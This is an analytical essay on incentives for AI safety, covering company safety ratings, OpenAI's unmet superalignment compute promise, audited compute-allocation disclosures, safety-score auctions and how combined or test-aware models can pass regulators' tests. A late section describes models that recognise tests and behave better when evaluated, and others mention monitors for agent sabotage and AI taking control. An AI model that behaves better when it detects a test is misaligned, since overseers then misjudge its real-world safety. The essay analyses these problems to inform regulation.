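| OpenAI | 0.93 | 1 | 2.31 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 2 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.79 | 3 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 4 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Meta | 0.71 | 5 | 1.10 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | 6 | 1.12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 7 | 1.02 | 7 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 8 | 1.17 | 4 |

Alibaba's model behaved slightly better than Google's, but Alibaba came last overall and Google came third. The July 2026 grades suggest that one reason was risk assessment, where Alibaba got an F and Google got a C+. They were closer on current harms, where Alibaba got a C- and Google got a C. Alibaba has not published a safety framework and did not answer the survey.

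A business choosing a chatbot should probably give more weight to the behaviour test. Someone worried about how Alibaba would handle a far more capable model has reason to care that the company has published no plan. Both can be right about Alibaba, but they need different information, and a single grade cannot provide it to both.

The correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which do well on both. The correlation between the companies' ranks is lower, at 0.45. Among the five companies below Google in the index, it is −0.70, so those whose models behaved better tended to have lower grades. But the overall grades of those five companies span only 0.19 points, so small changes in grading could reorder them.

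Investors have had the same trouble with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six rating agencies and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate above 0.9, partly because the agencies all try to predict whether a borrower will repay. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56% of the disagreement to differences in how agencies measured the same quality, 38% to differences in which qualities they covered, and 6% to differences in how they weighted them.

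The disagreement about Alibaba is mostly about coverage, since the behaviour test doesn't assess governance. Raters could reduce this confusion by saying more precisely what each grade covers, but differences in measurement would remain. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores on particular points. The same could happen when one expert grades a familiar AI company in several domains, and outsiders can't check because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

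When raters disagree, companies have less incentive to improve. A company with a bad grade from one rater can advertise a better grade from another, and a company that wants to do better gets conflicting advice about where to start.

### Can a company game its reputation?

Arbel argues that prestige can make up for a weakness of tax credits, which companies can game. In Arbel's view, a company cannot keep faking the technical achievement needed to top a public leaderboard or win other researchers' respect.

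The claim that leaderboards are hard to game is most convincing when outsiders run the test and hide the questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. They need these precautions because leaderboards are not inherently hard to game.

Ratings based on documents are easier to influence. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no published safety framework, but the July index gave them some credit for signing safety commitments, which takes very little effort. One expert dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". This advice is useful if the changes are worthwhile, and a company that follows it is not faking anything, but the company could still earn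 a better grade without making its models any safer.

Recognition from other researchers is probably the hardest kind to game, because they can read a paper and try the method themselves. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for breakthrough safety research, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. This requirement is tied much more closely to alignment than a grade for paperwork is, provided that the judges define safety research carefully. However, the same three companies have led the last three editions of the safety index. If they usually won the medals too, Mistral and xAI, the companies that most need to change, would have little reason to compete.

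### Awards in other industries

The proposed medal imitates the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the US government created in 1987 to encourage better goods and services. Winners receive no money. Arbel cites an official analysis that estimated benefits of about $820 for every dollar of cost, mostly from improvements that firms made while pursuing the award.

The economists Albert Link and John Scott produced that figure in 2011 by surveying organisations that had applied for the award and comparing their estimated gains with the programme's cost. Companies already committed to better management have more reason to apply, and might have made many of the same improvements anyway. Even if the award caused only 1% of the estimated gains, it would have produced $8.20 for every dollar spent and been a good use of public money, although the firms would have made the other 99% of the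 gains without it.

Arbel's other example is the Voluntary Protection Programs, run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Workplaces that meet its standards may fly a special flag and appear on the agency's website. Their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages.

A workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to join, so some of that difference exists before the programme can have any effect. Suppose half the factories in an industry have two injuries a year for every 100 workers and the other half have six, for an average of four. If only the safer half can join, members' injury rates will be 50% below average even if the programme prevents no injuries. A fairer test would compare the change in a factory's injury rate after it joined with the change over the same period at similar factories that had not joined yet. Some workplaces may also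 get in without meeting the entry standard. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the agency's controls did not ensure that only qualified workplaces took part.

Neither example shows that recognition fails, since a factory might improve in order to qualify, and the flag might encourage it to stay safe. But the figures don't show which firms improved because of recognition and which were already good. AI ratings have the same problem. Anthropic had the best grade in the first index in 2024, so most of what the experts admired may have been there before anyone graded it.

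### What changes after a low grade?

The first index gave Anthropic a C, Meta an F and the other four companies D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

Seven companies appear in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and in both editions since. Their average score was 1.40 in that edition, 1.64 in December 2025 and 1.47 in July 2026. After a year of mostly poor grades, the average had risen by 0.07, while one step on the grading scale is about 0.3. The comparison is rough, because the institute changed some indicators and a new expert joined the panel in 2026. A single rise after a bad grade also means little, since DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47.

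Meta's record is more encouraging. After failing the first index, it scored 1.06, 1.10 and then 1.32, and rose to fourth place. By July 2026 it had published a more detailed safety framework. The grades may have contributed, but there are other explanations. American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and several companies published fuller frameworks at about the same time. The experts also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after its leadership changed.

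In 2025 the institute advised Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had, and by July 2026 Anthropic had done so. The change is useful, and its timing is consistent with the recommendation having mattered, but it required little sacrifice. During the same period the leading companies weakened their promises to pause development, which would have required far more sacrifice to keep.

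A company can also respond to a bad grade by ignoring the graders. xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the year, and in 2026 the company failed to return the survey for the first time. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so not answering lowers the grade directly and leaves the experts with less to assess, but this is a small penalty for a company that has stopped caring about its grade.

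A more informative study would compare practices the index counts with similar ones it leaves out. If companies improved only the practices in the index, the grades would be a likely cause. If they improved both equally, new laws or customer pressure would be more plausible explanations.

### Can one grade describe a company?

The same experts who put Anthropic first in July criticised its "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. The two limits that Anthropic had refused to drop do not stop the military from using its models to help people choose targets. Sabina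 Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, described this as a weakness of rules based on types of use instead of outcomes (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

Anthropic could keep first place because of how the index combines grades. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it accounts for about 2% of the overall score. Dropping from an A to an F on that indicator would lower a company's score by only 0.07 points, and Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38. But the experts could choose their own weights. If they had all thought the matter serious enough to fail Anthropic in the whole domain, its score would have fallen to about 2.2, just below OpenAI's.

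There is no neutral way to decide how many points a company should lose for contributing to civilian deaths, or how many it should regain by publishing its system prompts. A reader who objects to all military work would rank the companies differently from one who thinks democracies need it. Publishing the six domain grades helps, but the current-harms grade still combines military work with privacy and test scores.

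News coverage leaves out even that detail. Krishan's headline calls Anthropic the "safest" AI company, in quotation marks, although Anthropic's grade is a C+. If customers and recruits remember only who came first, the leader has little reason to improve as long as its rivals do worse. Anthropic's score was 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 a year later, and it stayed in first place. A government or large customer could avoid this problem by rewarding every company that reached a fixed standard, such as a C or better in all six domains. No company would have qualified in July, because none got above a D+ for existential safety.

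## Can outsiders check how much a company spends on safety?

Most safety ratings depend on what companies publish, and companies can publish promises more easily than they can keep them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over the following four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had obtained so far to this work.

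### OpenAI's 20% promise

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that the work would become part of the company's broader research.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

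The more precise figure of 1–2% comes from an 18-month New Yorker investigation, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, and Arbel repeats it. Kahn's article gives the same numbers only in one source's example of how OpenAI might have interpreted its promise, providing 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Kahn's reporting therefore supports the claim that OpenAI fell far short, but not the 1–2% figure.

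The promise was also too vague to check. Kahn's source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or something else. OpenAI had said it expected "many teams" to contribute, so one team's share might not be the whole amount. The promise covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, not what it would have later. If a company's compute doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 chips would be only 1.25% of its chips by 2027.

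Outsiders could not have settled the matter even with a clear definition. They can sometimes estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI, a research group, used the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. But a data centre's power supply doesn't show what the chips inside it are doing. The people who knew had reason to keep quiet, because employees who left OpenAI risked losing their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never enforced that rule and was changing it.

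OpenAI got the good publicity in July 2023, regardless of what the team later received. There was no agreement on what evidence would show that the company had kept its commitment, no one to verify it, and no penalty for falling short.

### What a developer can report today

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives its own figures on how it divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Safety work used about 6% of research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

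That is a useful start, but it covers one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Gan also quotes Anthropic's registration statement for investors, in which the company says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor would need more detailed accounts to check the 6%.

### Verified disclosures, step by step

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a way to produce those accounts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company is not using any others.

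Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work:

1. The company logs every job its chips run. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran the job, along with details such as the code, the data and any further jobs it started.
2. AI tools and human reviewers classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. The company also estimates how much compute is idle.
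3. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Suppose safety researchers use 1,000 hours on H100s while capability researchers use 1,000 hours on chips that are four times as fast. They have used equal hours, but safety has received only 20% of the compute.
4. An outside auditor checks the estimate.
5. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

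The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not advancing capability, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were going to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the true figure were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

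Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate the result in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, with examples of a company developing AI at full speed and the same company after a deliberate slowdown. The percentages are rounded.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
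| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

At full speed, other research gets 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute. A company could quote either number, so a scheme that rewards a minimum share has to specify which total the share is measured against.

Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to evade it. A company might use outside compute that the auditor doesn't know about, or classify capability research as something else. Executives might lie, or employees might mislead both the auditor and their own bosses. The numbers can also shift in the company's favour without deliberate deception. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy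 pressure. In the blog version, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

If the 6% is a share of all compute, it matters much more for a safety minimum than for a limit on capability research. A company that reports using 20% for capability might be using 26%, which is still far below 64%. But a 6% error is larger than the 4% for other research in the full-speed example. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down a lot without being able to confirm that it did any safety research.

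Auditors may also see more than they can publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers of a compute disclosure might also have to trust the auditor for much of it, so the choice of auditor matters.

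Dean and Larsen suggest including the disclosure in the safety framework that California requires, and later in companies' financial reports, so that any that misreport their compute would face legal consequences as well as embarrassment.

### Where does alignment research end?

Even an honest company would struggle to classify some of its work. One approach is to count any work intended to make AI safer, but this makes it easy to relabel other work as safety, as with tax credits. Intentions are also a poor guide to results. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, warns that safety research can unintentionally speed up capabilities.

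Dean and Larsen instead classify research by its effect, counting any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. This rule is harder to exploit, but it excludes some valuable alignment research. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives past and current examples of work that advances both capabilities and alignment, and encourages people who work on capabilities to do more of it. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, a company trying to reach a safety target would have a reason to do less of this work, because it wouldn't count toward the target.

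Training from human feedback shows how much the choice of rule matters. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones people preferred. OpenAI described this as a current alignment technique in its 2023 announcement, but the technique also helped turn the company's models into popular products. Suppose a company uses 4% of its compute to study deception and 10% to train its next product on human feedback. Its safety share is 14% if the auditor classifies work by its purpose and 4% if the auditor classifies it by its effect.

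A reasonable compromise would be to count experiments whose main result is knowledge about alignment and leave out the routine training of products. For example, an experiment on how to supervise systems much smarter than people would count, even if it used the same training technique as a product. OpenAI warned that human feedback will eventually fail for such systems because people will not be able to judge their work.

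Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, is harder to classify because it may be unclear when a job starts whether its results will also help engineers build a better model. An auditor could count the study as safety research and any later engineering that uses its results as capability research. The proposed logs would help by recording which jobs a research project had started.

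Monitoring tools complicate the measurement because their use grows with sales. In the example above, safeguard classifiers rise from 4% to 11% of compute after the slowdown, but they remain about a fifth of the amount used to serve customers. If an auditor counted both classifiers and other research as safety, the company's safety share would rise from 8% to 22%, and half of that increase would come from checking more customers' requests. Those checks are worthwhile, but they are meant to catch misuse by customers and may do nothing to detect deception by the model itself.

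A monitor that watches the company's own AI agents for sabotage is closer to alignment work. But it may also make managers willing to assign those agents more research, which would speed up capability work. An auditor could count the cost of developing and running the monitor as safety spending, but not the cost of the agents' work.

Dean and Larsen say the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains with compute they have classified as something other than capability work. That test is sensible for a slowdown but not enough for a scheme that rewards alignment, because a company could fill the non-capability category with harmless work on other subjects. An auditor would also have to check that the work concerned alignment.

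Accounting rules can also discourage safety work by mistake. If a law applied only to models that took more than a set amount of compute to develop, and safety tests counted towards that amount, a company just below the limit could stay exempt by testing less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting the resources used to develop a model, and aims to avoid penalising companies for managing risk.

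### Publishing instead of classifying

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests avoiding most of the classification problem by requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its products would have to pay for the work and then share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly need to check that the code and results were public.

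However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raising it later to perhaps 25%.

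Safety research can still advance capabilities when it is published, and publication spreads those gains to every developer, including those that do little safety research. The proposal's calculations assume that giving 25% of compute to published safety research would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5% to capability research.

### What would a required share achieve?

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes setting a minimum share of compute for safety before AI becomes much more dangerous. Companies would commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The share would rise as models improved further.

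The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety accounts for about 20–30% of a plant's capital costs at the lower end. For the timing, ptd compares the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $700 billion, with the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3–6 billion. ptd calls the theft arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If the danger doubles with every five points, a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl is seven or eight doublings away, at a score of roughly 203–208.

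ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The size of one theft says little about how fast the danger grows, and a nuclear company knows much better what its safety money will buy. ptd also considers 25% too low, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass top experts at a score of about 210, but thinks companies might accept it. An early commitment would at least force them to agree on how to count, which OpenAI never did.

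The effect of a 25% minimum on capability research depends on where the compute comes from. A company that now gives safety 4% of its compute could reach 25% by buying 28% more and using all of it for safety. Capability research would still have as many chips as before. If the company's compute doubled every six months, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently did, it would grow by 28% in about two months.

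The AI Futures Project's plan also requires 25% for safety, but it reserves at least 70% for customers, which leaves no more than 5% for capability research. The later proposal by Larsen and Dean does not depend on a safety minimum. They estimate that limiting capability work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) by about a year. They think even that would probably be too little to prevent AI from taking control.

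### Who gives up the compute?

Gan's model of a single company compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. It starts from the same point as Gan's model of a race between three companies, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers, and a 75% chance of a catastrophe. With that split, the dangerous period lasts 18 months.

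Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by *e*^(−*S*). If *s* is the percentage of compute in safety research, knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/5)).

The first ½ represents what the company learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The square root means extra compute brings diminishing returns. The company needs about eight months to halve the danger at any later level of capability if it uses 5% of its compute for safety research, and about six months if it uses 14.8%.

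Taking the compute from customers leaves capability advancing on its original schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, so researchers learn more before each new level arrives, but the company is also exposed to the danger at each level for longer. Customers lose in both cases, because slower research delays better models. Gan compares plans under which customers lose the same amount, equal to about two months of service during the 18-month period.

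| Source of the extra safety compute | Share for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Customers | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Customers | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Customers | More than a third at first, falling in stages to 5% | 51.0% |
| Capability research | 14.3% throughout | 54.8% |

The last row assumes that customers can never use more than 45% of the compute. If they could use all the compute freed when capability research is finished, they would lose much more from delay and would do better to give up some compute earlier. In Gan's main calculation, capability research is the better source if customers could use less than 63.5% of the compute after the 18 months.

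The better source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute capability research already has. If research has more than about 64% of the company's compute, it is the better source regardless of how much customers can use later, because losing a small part delays progress less. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the extra compute from capability research, but acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal work, so research alone may be below 64%.

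Gan's best plans spend the most on safety early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger and customers lose less while models are weak. ptd's proposal instead raises the share spent on safety as models improve. Spending early makes sense if lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones. If they don't, or if much stronger AI makes safety research far more productive, spending later could be better.

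Gan assumes that safety compute works, so the fall from 75% to 51% is not evidence that it does. Gan chose the 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40%. Both the 75% and the 40% come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. With a starting probability of 25%, the best plan paid for by customers reduces it to 14%. The main calculation also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. In a version where it continues, a steady 14.5% for safety reduces the probability only from 99.98% to 99.25%.

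The model also leaves out much of what makes a required share hard to enforce. Its single company follows the plan and has no aims of its own, and its auditor can see every use of compute. Competitors appear only as a limit on how long the company can delay. In Gan's three-company race, by contrast, the companies offset part of the benefit of a 25% minimum by speeding up capability research.

Gan's tests show why classification matters. In them, a regulator has to choose fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. If safety research does not also advance capability, the regulator's choice is at most 0.15 percentage points worse than the best choice with full knowledge. If it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because the regulator could have required more safety work at the same cost to customers. Knowing whether safety research also advances capability would eliminate the largest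 gap, but knowing whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

### More compute, or more safety?

In Gan's formula, extra compute always produces extra knowledge, but a real company also needs researchers with good ideas. OpenAI's team had about 25 people, and according to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of compute held back their more ambitious plans, so more chips would probably have helped them. But a company that had to triple its safety compute in a month might run larger versions of the same experiments, and an auditor would correctly report that it had met the target.

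A fixed share can also penalise progress. If researchers found a way to run the same safety tests with half the compute, their company's safety share would fall although its models were no less safe. The AI Futures Project regards compute shares as an imperfect proxy and would prefer to limit risk directly, if independent assessors could estimate it well enough. It gives the example of companies agreeing to use safer AI algorithms that are ten times less efficient. This could be one of a company's largest safety expenses, but Dean and Larsen's rules would count the extra training compute as capability research.

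## Can a reward be tied to how safe a system tests?

A government could avoid classifying a company's compute by testing the finished model and paying the company if the model scores well. This works best when everyone trusts the score.

### An auction for the safer model

The simplest way to use a trusted score is to set a pass mark. But if a company may release any model that scores 90, it has no reason to aim for 95, because the extra work costs money and earns nothing. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, designed a competition that gives companies a reason to go further:

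1. A regulator announces a minimum safety score, a release date and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model safe and submits the model. It cannot recover the money if the model fails.
3. The regulator tests the models and bars any that fall below the minimum.
4. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random. Companies may release both models in a pair, but only the safer one earns the premium.

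The minimum score is a mandate, and the premium is a reward for beating a rival. Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction, because every company pays its bid, the money it spends on safety, whether or not it wins.

A company's spending depends on how much it values the premium. If that value is *v*, its best choice in equilibrium is to spend

*p* + *F* × *m*.

Reaching the minimum score costs *p*. *F* is the share of rivals that value the premium at less than *v*, and it equals the company's chance of winning. Those rivals value the premium at *m* on average.

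Suppose each rival is equally likely to value the premium at any amount from zero to $10 million, and one company values it at $6 million. Then 60% of its rivals value the premium less, at $3 million on average, so the company spends 60% of $3 million, or $1.8 million, more than the minimum requires. Its 60% chance of winning is worth $3.6 million, which leaves an expected gain of $1.8 million after the extra spending. Spending only $0.8 million extra would lower its chance of winning to 40%, and spending $3.2 million extra would raise it to 80%, but either would reduce its expected gain to $1.6 million.

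The premium also attracts companies that would otherwise stay out. If reaching the minimum costs $20 million and releasing the model is worth $19 million, the company above would lose $1 million under a simple pass mark. In the auction it expects to gain $0.8 million, so it enters.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a pass mark. The 20% is a rise in spending on safety, and safety scores or the number of models that pass could change by a different amount. Both figures come from calculations about hypothetical companies. The researchers drew each company's total gain from release and premium at random, first with every value equally likely and then with middling values more common. The premium made up between zero and half of that total. In 100,000 simulated contests, a company did worse if it departed from the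 formula while its rival followed it. The researchers then calculated how many companies would enter and how much the entrants would spend. The auction hardly changed participation when the minimum was very cheap or very expensive to meet, because almost every company entered in the first case and almost none did in the second.

The premiums in these calculations are also very large, averaging a quarter of everything a company stands to gain. In the paper's example, Google expects $3 billion from releasing a model, so a premium on that scale would have to be worth about $1 billion to it. The paper also suggests a tax credit of $10,000, which would make no difference to such a company. Faster approval might be worth $1 billion, but it would also bring powerful models to market sooner, which increases the danger in some of the race models above.

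Even with a large premium, the effect depends on how much it costs to meet the minimum. When every value is equally likely, the formula implies that entrants spend about 19% more than the minimum if meeting it costs a quarter of the most any company could gain, and about 12% more if it costs half.

Chance strongly affects who wins. If the two safest models are paired, the second-safest earns no premium, while a less safe model in another pair may earn one. The regulator could instead base the premium on rank, so that the company in the middle receives half of it.

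The auction also depends on whether the regulator can measure safety. Bornstein and colleagues assume that one number can represent it, that companies and the regulator draw their test data from the same source, and that spending more always makes a model safer. They checked the last assumption with image classifiers that identify a person's gender from a photograph. When they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This shows that a developer can make one simple system fairer by spending more on data, but it is weak evidence about alignment research.

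### When a safety score measures capability

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety tests measured anything other than general ability. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found the single scale that best captured the differences between the models. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score.

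They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
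| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so several of the safety tests tracked capability as closely as an ordinary capability test would. Scores on QuALITY, a test researchers had used to study how people could supervise very capable systems, had a correlation of 0.92 with training compute. A reward for high QuALITY scores would therefore have gone mostly to the developers that used the most compute.

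These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be different for today's models. But the results still show that it is hard to choose a test by its name. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern moral behaviour, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does, and a model that knows lying is wrong can still lie.

The formula used to measure calibration also matters. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration and found that one had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other 0.20. A funder that chose the first would mostly be paying for correct answers.

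An improvement can be useful even when the correlation is high. If a larger model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users benefit. But the developer already had good commercial reasons to build the larger model, so the reward leads to little improvement that would not have happened anyway.

A funder could instead compare each model with others of similar capability. If models at one level usually score 80 on a safety test, a model that scores 84 would earn credit for four points. This removes the automatic advantage of a larger model, but it gives a company a reason to make its model look less capable. On a test like Sycophancy, where an unadjusted reward would favour the weakest models, the adjustment would remove their advantage instead. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, because random scores would also be unrelated to capability.

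### How failing models can pass together

A funder that distrusts any single test might require a company to pass several. Suppose the pass mark is 80 on two tests, one for refusing dangerous requests and one for honesty. Model A scores 100 and 70, and model B scores 70 and 100, so each fails one test. If the company sends each question to one of the two models at random, the combined system averages 85 on each test and passes, although the company has improved neither model.

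*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes in which a company pays an entry fee for a licence whose value depends on how its system answers test questions. A perfect scheme would attract every company whose system complies and no company whose system fails. The paper proves that, apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, such a scheme exists if and only if every mixture of failing systems also fails.

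The reason is that a company mixing A and B expects to earn the average of what it would earn from each alone. Suppose the fee is $1 million and the licence would be worth $0.9 million on average to a company using either A or B alone. A company that mixes them also expects $0.9 million and stays out. But an honest company might have one model that gets 85% of the questions right on both tests. Its results would look the same as the mixture's, so it would also expect $0.9 million and stay out, even though its model complies. If the regulator raised the payment for those results above $1 million, using A or B alone would become profitable too.

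Whether the mixture should pass depends on how people use it. Someone who asks each question once gets as many good answers from the mixture as from the honest model, but an attacker can repeat a request until it reaches B. Suppose A refuses every dangerous request, while B always refuses 70% of them and always answers the other 30%. If the attacker repeats a request that B will answer, each attempt has a 50% chance of reaching B, and five attempts have a 97% chance of reaching it at least once. Against this attacker, the mixture is hardly safer than B, which failed the test.

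Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three invented models that a regulator had prohibited, each with its own pattern of results. A company that switched between the models at random produced a pattern unlike any of the three. A regulator that compared this pattern with each prohibited pattern separately licensed the company, but a regulator that also considered mixtures of them refused.

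They also tested a licence that met the condition, using two systems that classified photographs of birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of water, so a system could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The licence for the system that relied on backgrounds was never worth its entry fee of 15, while the better system's licence reached the maximum value of 250. The regulator needed 300 samples to set up the comparison. It also had to describe in advance what relying on the background would look like, which would be much harder to do for a behaviour such as deception.

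A rule that requires a pass on every test usually breaks the condition. One alternative is to reject every system whose results a mixture of failing models could produce, but this also rejects the honest model that scores 85 on both tests. Another is to require an average above 85, which A, B and their mixture all fail to reach. However, a model that scores 100 for refusals and 75 for honesty now passes, although it would have failed the original honesty test. The single score in the auction has the same weakness if it is an average.

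An auditor could avoid the choice by testing each model separately, but that requires more access than Singh and colleagues give their regulator, who sees only the answers. Banning combinations of models would also be a mistake, because a company may have a good reason to send medical questions to one model and programming questions to another, and the combination may be safer than either model alone.

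### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI has reported that its models can sometimes tell a test from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score as safer than it is with customers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 5% if it recognised half of the tests, and 2% if it recognised four out of five.

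This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. A developer that tries several training methods and keeps the version with the best score may choose the model that is best at recognising tests. In the auction, the model with a 2% rate would win the premium over the model with a 5% rate, although they are equally dangerous in use.

A verifier could reduce the problem by examining a sample of real tasks after release, with customers' personal details removed, since the model would have no test to recognise. The funder could hold back part of the reward until the results were in. This would take longer and raise privacy concerns, and serious misbehaviour might be too rare to appear in the sample.

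### What happens to safety work that nobody measures

Rewarding a test score can do harm, even if the test is accurate, when the test covers only part of safety. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The school may do better with a smaller bonus, or none, even if the tests are accurate.

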